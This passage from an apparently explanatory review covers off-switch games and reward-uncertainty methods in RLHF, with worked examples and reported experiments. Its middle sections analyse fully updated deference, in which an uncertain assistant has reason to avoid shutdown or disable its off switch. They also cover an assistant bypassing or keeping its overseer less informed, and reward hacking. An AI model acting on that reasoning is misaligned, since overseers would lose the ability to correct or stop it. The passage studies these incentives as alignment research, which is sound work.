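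Benavoli and colleagues also analyse a version in which she can say that options are incomparable, and keeps the status quo unless the new option is better on every utility. They prove the following:

- If she is rational, no alternative is better than deferring on every utility, whether or not the assistant is uncertain.
- If she is boundedly rational and the assistant has no uncertainty, deferring always loses to an alternative. This covers only cases in which one option beats the other on every utility.
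- If she is boundedly rational and the assistant is uncertain, the result depends on the case.

The guarantee for a rational overseer is weaker with several utilities than with one. When A and B are incomparable, no option is better than deferring or than sending A without asking, so under the theorem the assistant may defer but doesn't have to. Benavoli and colleagues expect an assistant to defer more often when it has several utilities to learn, because it will be more uncertain, but they don't prove this.

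### When asking costs effort

The results so far assume that answering takes the overseer no effort. If each message does take her some effort, the assistant should defer only when the advantage of deferring at least makes up for the one extra message it requires. An assistant with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a rational overseer, because it can already predict her decision.

An uncertain assistant may stop asking too. In the table above, the advantage of deferring to an overseer who makes no errors is 0.20 when s is 1 but only 0.0004 when s is 0.2, so almost any penalty for asking would outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep supervising not to penalize messages.

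The penalty for each message is set as a fraction of the absolute utility of the status quo. This is awkward because adding the same amount to every utility could greatly increase the penalty without changing the person's preferences. A developer would instead have to compare the effort of answering with some concrete outcome.

### Deference that fades as the assistant learns

As the assistant learns, s shrinks, and so does the benefit of asking. The two story replies show how quickly this can happen. In the Gaussian-process example, the gap between A and B had a prior variance of 2 and each answer had a noise variance of 1. Suppose the assistant can send A, send B, or let the overseer make the final choice. The exact posterior gives these values, measured relative to sending B:

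| Her answers so far | Send A | Let her choose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A, then B | 0 | 0.18 |
| A, then A | 1.26 | 1.19 |

After the person has chosen A once, deferring to her and sending A directly are equally good, because if she now chose B, the two choices would cancel out and the assistant would have no reason to favour either reply. After she has chosen A twice, A would remain the better bet even if she now chose B, but an assistant that had deferred would have to send B.

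Overriding a person can be good for her if the assistant's model of her is accurate. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent acting on a person's inferred preferences can do better than one that follows instructions literally, if the person is not perfectly rational. But the assistant may become confident in the wrong values.

This is the core of an objection known as *fully updated deference*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the person's utility. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

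Suppose an assistant considers three utility functions equally likely, and the best outcome under each is worthless under the other two. If it picks one and maximizes it, it expects a third of the best possible value. If people would achieve half of the best possible value without it, letting them shut it down is better than guessing. But staying on, finding out which function is right and then maximizing it would achieve nearly all of the value. An assistant that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is still uncertain. If the true utility function isn't among the three, it will eventually pursue the wrong goal, and people won't be able to stop it.

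*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell replied that the problem arises only if the prior gives the true utility function zero probability, which a good prior should never do. Even a slightly wrong function could leave people far better off than they would be on their own. He also argued that continuing to observe is itself an action, and that the assistant should ask permission to do it unless it is certain to be harmless.

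Yudkowsky answered that an assistant stops learning when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. It then maximizes the average of the utility functions it still considers possible. He expects that average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently state. A perfect rule would produce an assistant that nobody needed to switch off, but it wouldn't make an imperfect assistant accept correction.

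Researchers disagree mainly about whether an assistant could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Yudkowsky worries that it could. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a programmer's error in the modelled reward function removes the assistant's incentive to obey shutdown commands. The limits of preference data also support Yudkowsky's worry, since collecting more answers from the overseer doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how the overseer answers. Carey recommends looking for systems whose obedience depends on fewer parts being correct, such as one small module that developers have checked.

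A more modest argument for uncertainty is that asking first would prevent some mistakes while the assistant is learning. That period could be long, but a commenter in the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* notes that a distribution over reward functions makes a difference only while there is still something to learn. The assistant also needs a learning procedure that ends up with the right values, and being uncertain doesn't provide one.

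The objection is weaker when the uncertainty comes from value spread. If the overseer's priorities change from day to day, the assistant can't learn today's priorities from even a complete record of her past answers, so the advantage of asking in the candour and kindness example doesn't shrink. The assistant would still stop asking if it could predict her priorities from something other than her choice.

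*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. In this version, the AI's incentive to defer by asking comes from the rewards it receives during training, and doesn't depend on uncertainty about the person's utility.

### When each side has private information

The original theorem assumes the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that an assistant may do best to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

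In their example, someone wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

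If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can raise this to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code does little harm when it fails, and she can now infer from a request that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing useful to what the person already knows, and that it never needs to defer if the person's observations add nothing to its own. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When she can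 see the whole number, the assistant runs one of its two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 1.33.

Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the person a few more messages, can also make it defer less. But if it can tell her everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again. Some of these effects persist even if she draws no conclusions from being asked. In that case, giving her more information can lower the payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

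*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an assistant that learns a person's values will obey shutdown requests. One is that the assistant knows what the person has observed. Another is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

In the file-deletion examples, the person gains on average when the assistant asks less often. Garber and colleagues point out that this is a problem only if the payoff leaves out something she cares about, which they consider likely because simple payoff functions can't express every human preference. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

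## How uncertainty changes the objective being optimized

An assistant can't ask the overseer about everything. When it acts without asking, it needs a rule that turns uncertainty about her values into a single quantity to maximize. Developers need the same kind of rule when they train a chatbot on far more responses than anyone could check. Many methods subtract a penalty from the reward of any response whose value is uncertain. Whether that makes sense depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

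### A trusted average needs no penalty

Suppose a learner assigns an 80% chance to one reply being worth 2 to the overseer and a 20% chance to it being worth −2, for an average of 1.2. A safer reply is certain to be worth 0.5. If those probabilities are reliable, the learner should send the first reply, which is worth 0.7 more on average. The possible loss has already lowered the average from 2 to 1.2, so adding a penalty for that risk would count it twice.

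People often refuse bets that would make them money on average, mostly because losing $1,000 hurts them more than winning $1,000 pleases them. Utilities already include that difference.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proves that if the reward function comes from a known distribution, a policy's expected reward depends only on the mean reward of each response, so the variance has no effect when a policy is trained to maximize expected reward.

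### The optimizer's curse

A common argument for a penalty is that the option with the highest estimate is often an overestimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than they expected. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest one favours options with positive errors. With 30 options, the average shortfall would be about 2.

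The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* corrects the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. A raw estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the person choosing knows the estimates and not the true values, so she needs numbers that are right on average given the estimates. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0, and both they and the errors have a variance of 1. The posterior mean is then half the estimate. The highest of three estimates averages 1.20, but the option it belongs to is worth 0.60 on average, as the posterior mean predicts.

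If every estimate is equally noisy, this correction lowers expectations without changing the choice, but unequal noise can change the ranking. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6. Here the correction acts like a penalty on uncertainty, but it can also raise estimates, because it pulls them towards the prior mean from both sides. An estimate of −3 with an error variance of 4 rises to −0.6, whereas a penalty would lower it further.

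The curse therefore affects raw estimates, including reward models fitted by maximum likelihood, but not correct posterior means. The right prior is hard to find, though, as a commenter on the forum essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected, and the error from a wrong one grows as the system searches more options. If the true values have a variance of only 0.25 and the learner assumes 1, then with three options it expects 0.47 from its choice and gets 0.19. With 1,000 options, it expects 1.81 and gets 0.72.

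### Good reasons for caution

Error in the reward model is the main reason for caution in training chatbots, because training searches intensively for responses that the model scores highly. Training also changes which responses the reward model has to score, and some may be unlike any that people compared. Wang, Liu and Blanchet give an upper bound on the average error in the reward under the trained policy, which rises with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The error may grow more slowly than the bound, but the original comparisons can't rule out growth that fast.

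Irreversible losses are a weak reason to add a margin of safety if the reward reflects how bad they are, because the expected reward then already includes them. But a reward model that scores one reply at a time may leave out what the reply makes impossible later. For example, once the assistant sends the overseer's story to a magazine, she may not be able to send that magazine a better draft. The best fix is to include the value of the lost opportunity in the reward. If nobody can estimate that value, a margin of safety is a crude substitute.

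An agent that can ask the overseer before acting also has reason to hold back, as in the off-switch game. In that case the objective needs no added penalty, because expected utility already includes the benefit of asking.

### A cautious reward derived from an adversary

If the learner doesn't trust its probabilities, it can prepare for them to be wrong. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who replaces the learner's distribution p over a response's reward r with a worse distribution q. The adversary pays for the distortion, at a price of b for each unit of KL divergence between q and p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

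cautious reward = minimum over q of [ average of r under q + b · KL(q ‖ p) ]

To find the minimum, define a distribution q* that gives low rewards more weight than p does:

q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/b) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(−r/b) under p

Taking logarithms gives r = −b log(q*(r)/p(r)) − b log Z. Substituting this into the adversary's total gives

average of r under q + b · KL(q ‖ p) = b · KL(q ‖ q*) − b log Z

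KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the adversary's best choice is q = q*. What remains is

cautious reward = −b log E[exp(−r/b)]

where E is the average under p. This quantity is known as the *entropic risk measure*.

Three existing rules for combining the scores of several reward models follow from it. When b is very large, distortion costs too much to be worthwhile, and the formula gives the mean. As b approaches zero, distortion is almost free, and the formula approaches the lowest reward that p considers possible. If p is normal, it gives exactly

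mean − variance / (2b)

For other distributions this is an approximation, which leaves out terms for skewness and other features of the distribution's shape.

### Eight reward models against two

Suppose developers train ten reward models separately and use the spread of their scores as p. Eight of them score a reply 2, and two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. At b = 1, the exact formula gives

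−log(0.8 e^(−2) + 0.2 e^2) = −log(1.586) ≈ −0.46

The adversary has raised the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 93%. The safe reply is still worth 0.5.

| b | Exact cautious reward | Mean − variance/(2b) | Better than the safe reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.20 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.56 | Exact: no. Approximation: yes |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 | No |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 | No |
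| Near zero | −2 | No lower limit | No |

At b = 2 the two formulas lead to different choices. The approximation isn't cautious enough there, because it ignores how far the two low scores lie from the rest. At b = 0.25 it is too cautious. Its value of −3.92 is below every model's score, so no weighted average of the ten scores could produce it. Adding the next term, for skewness, doesn't help, since at b = 1 it moves the approximation from −0.08 to −1.10, further from the exact answer.

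Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to reveal the shape of the distribution. With five models, the estimated variance alone is typically off by about 71% of the true variance. The exact formula also tends to give values that are too high in small samples. If a fifth of all possible reward models would score the reply −2, a random sample of five would contain none of them a third of the time. But the approximation is least reliable when only a minority of models detect a serious fault, which is the case a cautious developer cares about most.

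Developers also have to choose b. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the strength of the KL penalty in training, which leaves one less setting to tune, but they acknowledge that the two serve different purposes. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, while b reflects how wrong the reward model might be. A developer with a good reward model and a poor starting policy would want a small KL penalty and little pessimism, and a shared b can't provide both.

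### The optimistic version

The same paper also derives a formula with the opposite sign:

optimistic reward = b log E[exp(r/b)]

For a normal distribution, this equals the mean plus variance/(2b), so uncertainty raises a response's value. The reply with eight high scores and two low ones has a value of 1.78 at b = 1.

This result comes from an approach that treats choosing an action as inference. It assumes that a response's probability of being "optimal" is proportional to exp(r/b). The learner then infers which responses are likely, given that the response was optimal. If r is known, the assumption causes no problem, because the logarithm undoes the exponential. If r is uncertain, the learner averages the exponentials, and high rewards dominate the average. At b = 1, a response with a reward of 2 is about 55 times as likely to be optimal as one with a reward of −2.

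Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under that assumption. Under expected utility, the same beliefs give 1.2 instead. Uncertainty alone justifies neither the bonus, which comes from assuming that success depends exponentially on reward, nor the penalty, which comes from assuming an adversary.

### Which variance should be penalized?

Both formulas accept any distribution p, whatever its spread represents, and that differs between reward models. *RewardUQ* explains that ensembles and Bayesian reward models estimate the learner's uncertainty, while models that output a mean and a variance estimate randomness in the labels. Papers have used both kinds of estimate to penalize rewards. Hahami and colleagues offer their formula for any reward model that outputs a distribution, but add that the variance is useful only if it tracks the learner's uncertainty.

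Earlier work on reinforcement learning separated the risk from a wrong model from randomness in the outcome. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) proposed a criterion that penalizes only the risk from a wrong model. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) let an expert weight each separately. With human feedback, the randomness also has to be divided, because errors in eliciting preferences call for different treatment than spread in the values themselves.

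The system should average out elicitation error. Suppose a long, technical reply is worth 2 to the overseer, but her judgments of it have an error variance of 4. A short reply is worth 1.2, with an error variance of 1. Penalizing these variances at b = 1 gives 0 for the long reply and 0.7 for the short one, so the system learns to send replies that are easy to judge. If she has judged each reply 100 times, the variance of the average is only 0.04 for the long reply and 0.01 for the short one. Penalizing these smaller variances gives 1.98 and about 1.2, so the system prefers the long reply, which is worth more to her. An error she makes every time adds no variance, so a variance penalty doesn't account for it.

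Penalizing value spread is itself a value judgement. In an earlier example, the blunt reply was worth 10 on the 60% of days when the overseer cares most about candour and 0 on the other days, while the warm reply was always worth 4. The blunt reply has the higher average, 6, and a variance of 24. At b = 4 the penalty is 3, which lowers the blunt reply's score to 3 and makes the warm reply the choice. The overseer might approve, because she would rather never receive a reply she hates, or she might say that the 10 already expressed how much she values candour on those days. The penalty gives her worst days extra weight whichever view she holds, and more data won't make it fade.

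That judgement is sometimes good. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored responses cautiously, their reward models gave the higher score to harmful responses much less often, and most people would agree that harm should outweigh helpfulness there. But a developer who applies the same penalty everywhere will get a system that avoids anything people have mixed feelings about, including frank criticism and unusual fiction. Where possible, it is better to find out what the overseer cares about today.

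The case for a penalty is strongest when the uncertainty is the learner's, because optimizing hard against a wrong reward model leads to overestimated rewards. The penalty also shrinks as people give more feedback. But if the policy avoids unfamiliar responses and developers collect feedback only on what the policy produces, nobody will ever judge those responses, and the learner will stay uncertain about them. *RewardUQ* describes using the same uncertainty estimate both to penalize uncertain responses during policy training and to select them for people to judge next. If feedback is easy to get, developers should ask first and penalize the uncertainty that remains.

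A single total variance hides these differences. Suppose three replies each have an average of 2 and a total variance of 4:

| Reply | Source of the variance | After many more answers | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and technical | The overseer misjudges it in both directions | Her answers still vary, but the average is precise | Use the average |
| Blunt | She is torn between candour and kindness | Her values still vary | Ask which matters now, or how much bad days should count |
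| Unlike anything in the data | The learner has almost no relevant answers | The variance nearly disappears | Investigate, or penalize if that is impossible |

At b = 1, a penalty on total variance reduces all three to 0, and the safe reply worth 0.5 beats them all.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines the sources in this way. Its score for an action is

average value / (1 + λ(α × model disagreement + β × annotator disagreement))

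where λ, α and β are settings. The justification is an assumption that the reward is likely to be more wrong wherever either kind of disagreement is higher. That is plausible for disagreement between models. Annotators can disagree about a reply because it is hard to read or because they want different things, and the average reward may be accurate in both cases. Setting β to zero would remove their disagreement from the score.

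Another problem with dividing is that uncertainty raises the score when values are negative. With all the settings at 1, an action worth −4 with a model disagreement of 1 scores −2, which beats an action certain to be worth −3. The paper proves that uncertainty lowers the score, but only for positive average values. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

### Minimizing regret instead of protecting the worst case

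Standard robust training maximizes a policy's reward in the worst plausible case. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also use an adversary, but their objective is minimax regret. Their method minimizes the most a policy could fall short of the best policy for the same plausible reward function.

A *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The method allows every distribution over reward functions within a distance δ of the learned reward. Since only mean rewards matter, this simplifies to a budget for each prompt. The adversary may change the rewards of the possible responses by a total of δ. If response i has learned reward r_i and the policy gives it probability π_i, then

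worst-case regret = δ + (largest value of r_i − δπ_i) − (policy's average reward)

The adversary does the most damage by using its whole budget to raise the score of one response that already has a high score but a low probability under the policy. The policy limits this damage by giving such responses some probability.

The two earlier replies have learned rewards of 1.2 and 0.5. If δ is below 0.7, no allowed error can reverse their order, and the method always sends the first reply. At δ = 1, it sends the first reply 85% of the time. With the same budget, the worst-case method sends each reply half the time, because its adversary lowers the reward of whichever reply the method is more likely to send.

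If the learned rewards are correct, the regret policy gets an average reward of 1.10 and the worst-case policy gets 0.85. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that the regret policy always does at least as well as the worst-case policy if the learned reward ranks the replies correctly. But in that case, always sending the top-ranked reply would do better still, with a reward of 1.2 here. The theorem therefore shows that the regret policy loses no more reward by hedging than the worst-case policy does, but not that hedging is worthwhile. If the top-ranked reply's true reward is 0.2, the worst-case policy does better, averaging 0.35 against the regret policy's 0.25.

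A chatbot has too many possible responses to list, so training uses a sample of 16 for each prompt. The algorithm adds a bonus to the rewards, and most of this bonus goes to sampled responses with high scores and low probabilities. It also increases the budget as the policy moves away from its starting point and the reward model likely becomes less accurate.

The experiments trained a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters using one reward model and evaluated it with another, called the "gold" model. The table gives each method's best improvement over the starting policy, measured by the gold model and averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, used here without a KL penalty.

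| Method | Gold model | Training reward model at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The comparison with worst-case reward is the clearest result, since both methods used the same training system and the same information about the budget. The advantage over ordinary training is less certain because the simpler regret method did worse than GRPO. The gain therefore depends on spreading the bonus and adjusting the budget, and those settings were chosen after a search.

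The gold model is also a reward model, not a group of people, and the researchers used it for more than evaluation. They used it to label the 20,000 pairs on which they fine-tuned the training reward model, to set the initial budget and to tune the other settings. Picking each method's best point also requires the gold model, so a developer without one wouldn't know when to stop.

The benefit also depended on the quality of the training reward model. The one in the table agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. At 73.6% agreement, the methods differed more and overoptimization was worse. At 95.2%, the methods performed similarly.

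This approach does not penalize the variance of a known distribution, and its budget covers only errors in the mean. It works well for elicitation error and the learner's uncertainty. When the overseer herself is torn, it settles the conflict by averaging her values, which still requires a common unit for what she values on days when she favours candour and on days when she favours kindness.

### Over-caution and the choice of a safe baseline

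Taking the minimum over an ensemble gives the same reply a more conservative score as developers add models. If the models' scores for a reply are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 below the mean, and the lowest of 30 is about 2.04 below it. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse, since picking the lowest estimate tends to select one that is too low.

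Over-caution can also look like success. In one test of *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting*, an agent moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 and three traps that gave misleading rewards. The method cut trap visits by 93.6%, but an agent that never moved would also have avoided every trap. The average reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23, which the paper attributes to avoiding the traps. With a goal worth 10, an average that low suggests that the agent seldom reached it.

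A cautious system needs a fallback, which is often the policy from before reinforcement learning. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) recommends a stronger KL penalty when the reward model is unsure, to keep the policy closer to that starting point, and a weaker one when it is confident. With the regret method, the ideal policy instead approaches an equal chance of every possible response as the method's budget grows. That is a reasonable hedge between two good replies, but most possible strings of text are gibberish. In practice, the algorithm works only with responses that the current policy has generated.

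The baseline also affects how developers should measure uncertainty. Suppose two reward models score three replies to the short-story question:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Variance of the score | Advantage over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 and 1 |
| B (warm) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 and 0 |
| C (vague praise) | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 and 3 |

A and C have the same average, so a penalty on the variance of the scores picks C. But comparisons don't determine a reward model's overall level, so subtracting 4 from all of Model 1's scores would leave its predictions unchanged. A would then score 1 from both models, C would score −1 and 3, and the same penalty would pick A, so the choice depends on an arbitrary constant.

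Penalizing the variance of the advantage over a baseline keeps the choice from depending on the constants the reward models use. With B as the baseline, both models score A higher by 1, while C could be worse than B, so the penalized objective favors A. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) makes a related change by adding a reference point to its uncertainty penalty, to capture how far responses have moved from those of the fine-tuned starting model.

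A baseline's advantage over itself is zero under every model, so this kind of penalty always favours the baseline. If C were the baseline, A would have an advantage of 2 under one model and −2 under the other, and the system would keep giving vague praise. Developers need direct evidence that people find a baseline acceptable before penalizing departures from it.

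## Experiments with uncertainty-aware reward models

To test whether it helps to carry uncertainty through training, experimenters need a stand-in for the overseer's true values. People can't judge every response a system produces during training, so experimenters often use the scores of a *gold* model, as in the regret experiments. A gold model gives each response one fixed score, so it can't represent an overseer who is torn between candour and kindness. These experiments can therefore test how well a method handles the learner's uncertainty and any elicitation error the experimenter adds, but not how well it handles value spread.

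### Ensembles in 2023

The 2023 experiments used ensembles, treating disagreement between separately trained reward models as an estimate of the learner's uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a gold model in place of people and, in some runs, flipped 25% of its answers to imitate elicitation error. They compared a single reward model with ensembles scored in two cautious ways, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. When the system generated many responses and kept the one with the highest score, both methods almost eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, both methods always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

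Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar comparisons could give very different rewards to the responses that training produced. Ensembles did better than single models, and worked best when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But the members still shared some errors. For example, they all tended to overrate answers formatted as lists, so the trained system wrote more lists.

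An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make. If five models each overrate numbered lists by 2 points, the variance of their scores is zero, and even the lowest score is 2 points too high.

### Accuracy and calibration

*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training and compares four ways of attaching error bars to a reward:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that share one frozen language model
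- an ensemble of eight sets of *adapters*, which are small trainable additions inside the language model
- one model run 20 times with different parts switched off at random
- a single linear layer with a Laplace approximation to its posterior

All four measure the learner's uncertainty, and the comparison penalizes nothing. The truth is RewardBench, where each pair has one response labelled as better. A model counts as confident about a pair if the error bars of the two responses don't overlap. If w is the share of pairs it gets right, the ranking score is

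(confident and right) / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

where both numerators are shares of all pairs. Suppose a model gets 80% of pairs right and is confident about half of those, but about only a quarter of its mistakes. Its score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.34. If its error bars shrank to nothing, it would be confident about everything and score 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36 = 0.40. At this level of accuracy, admitting doubt raises the score only for pairs that the model gets right less than 70% of the time. An ordinary point estimate could therefore rank well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

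None of the four methods was consistently best, and the choice of method mattered less than the starting model. The linear layer and the ensemble of small networks did much better when built on a language model already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs than on a general-purpose one. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

They also measured *calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For the two models they examined most closely, this error was below 10 percentage points for every method. The upper and lower bounds on the probabilities had an average error below 1 percentage point, but this is an easier test because bounds wide enough to include every possibility are never wrong.

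Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, test error bars by how well they identify reliable predictions. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. They set aside a fifth of the training data and adjust the ranges until they contain about 90% of the scores in it, a technique called *conformal prediction*. Each method then selects the half of the test responses it is surest about, and they measure how much of the variation in the recorded scores its predictions explain:

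| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best model-based rival | 0.527 | 0.769 | 0.955 |
| Best interval-based rival | 0.521 | 0.770 | 0.940 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The experiments treat the scores recorded in each dataset as true values, and UltraFeedback's scores came from an AI model. The width of a range mainly reflects how much the recorded scores vary among responses that the reward model represents similarly, so it combines elicitation error, value spread and disagreement between people. The methods also select different halves of the responses, so one could do well by selecting easy ones.

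### A reweighting rule without a training run

Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments only test score prediction, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work. For training, they propose modifying GRPO, which scores a group of responses to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages each response.

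In their example, a good response scores 8 and a wordy one that the reward model misjudges scores 20. The group average is 9, so the good response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one gets 1.66. They propose multiplying each advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the response's range. The signal variance is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance, and its square root replaces the standard deviation in the advantage.

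Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the wordy response and 1 for each of the other three. The scores have a variance of about 44, so the signal variance is about 18. The wordy response's advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.40, which is a clear improvement. But the formula still subtracts the unweighted average of 9, so the good response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, and training would discourage it slightly more than before. Weighting the average by reliability as well would fix this.

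### Training with a variable KL penalty

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward, so that the policy moves less where the reward is uncertain. For each combination of language model and reward source, they trained 80 policies this way and 80 with ordinary PPO.

One experiment took the variance from ten reward models and used a larger reward model as the ground truth. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. In the other experiments, a commercial chatbot was told to represent a diverse population and gave each response a range of scores, wider where it expected people to disagree. Each training reward was a random draw from this range, and the midpoint served as the ground truth. This treats predicted disagreement between people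 as elicitation error around a correct average.

With these ranges, the share of policies that got worse fell by 5 to 29 percentage points in all six comparisons. The average true score did not change significantly in any of them. Fewer policies got worse because the variance between training runs was 2.5 to 9 times smaller.

If the final scores are roughly normal, the reported failure rates and variances imply that ordinary training improved the true score in these runs by only about 0.02 to 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. The comparison may also favour the new method by giving it a stronger KL penalty. As the algorithm is written, ordinary training multiplies the penalty by 1, while the new method would multiply it by the variance, which is 33 for a range 20 points wide. A stronger penalty alone could make the runs more alike, so a fair test would give ordinary training a penalty of the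 same average strength.

### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, leave the KL penalty alone and change the reward. The paper has been rewritten since it first appeared, and the newer version replaces each reward R with

(R − c) / variance of R

where c is the average reward for the prompt, giving more weight to rewards with less variance. Suppose the blunt reply A scores 4 with a variance of 9, while the warm reply B scores 2 and the vague reply C scores 1, each with a variance of 1. The table gives the push that each reply receives, after subtracting the average where the method doesn't already do so:

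| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1.67 | −0.33 | −1.33 |
| Subtract 0.1 × variance | 1.13 | −0.07 | −1.07 |
| Subtract 1 × variance | −3.67 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Divide by variance | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.63 |

Subtracting the variance either changes little or turns the highest-scoring reply into the worst. Dividing gives less weight to A's score whether it is high or low. If A scored −1 instead of 4, its push would be −0.26, weaker than C's −0.37. This resembles the correction for the optimizer's curse, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average whether they are above or below it.

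A theorem supports the choice. Let v be the change a method would make to the policy if it knew the true rewards. For small changes and normally distributed errors, the chance that the method makes the policy worse is

Φ( −(true gain from v) / (standard deviation of the error in the estimated gain from v) )

Dividing by the variance minimizes this chance when the errors are independent. For three replies with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and variances of 1, 1 and 9, the chance is 23%, compared with 30% for a method that ignores the variances.

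The theorem doesn't cover language-model training directly. The changes it allows are too small for a computer to represent when responses are hundreds of words long, and the exact version of the method is impractical there, so the researchers combine the new score with an ordinary KL penalty. They tested this compromise with 20 reward models that shared one language model. Each training run used one of them as the reward and the other 19 to estimate its variance. The truth was a separate reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public research project. The table gives the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy, at two limits on KL divergence:

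| Method | Pythia-1.4B, KL up to 0.5 | Pythia-1.4B, KL up to 8 | Qwen2.5-7B, KL up to 0.5 | Qwen2.5-7B, KL up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Subtract 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| Divide by variance | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

The result for the larger Qwen model and the failure of the subtracted penalty are both striking. These language-model tests used only a penalty multiplier of 0.1. Coste and colleagues had found that value to be the best in their own experiments, but the best value depends on the scale of the rewards.

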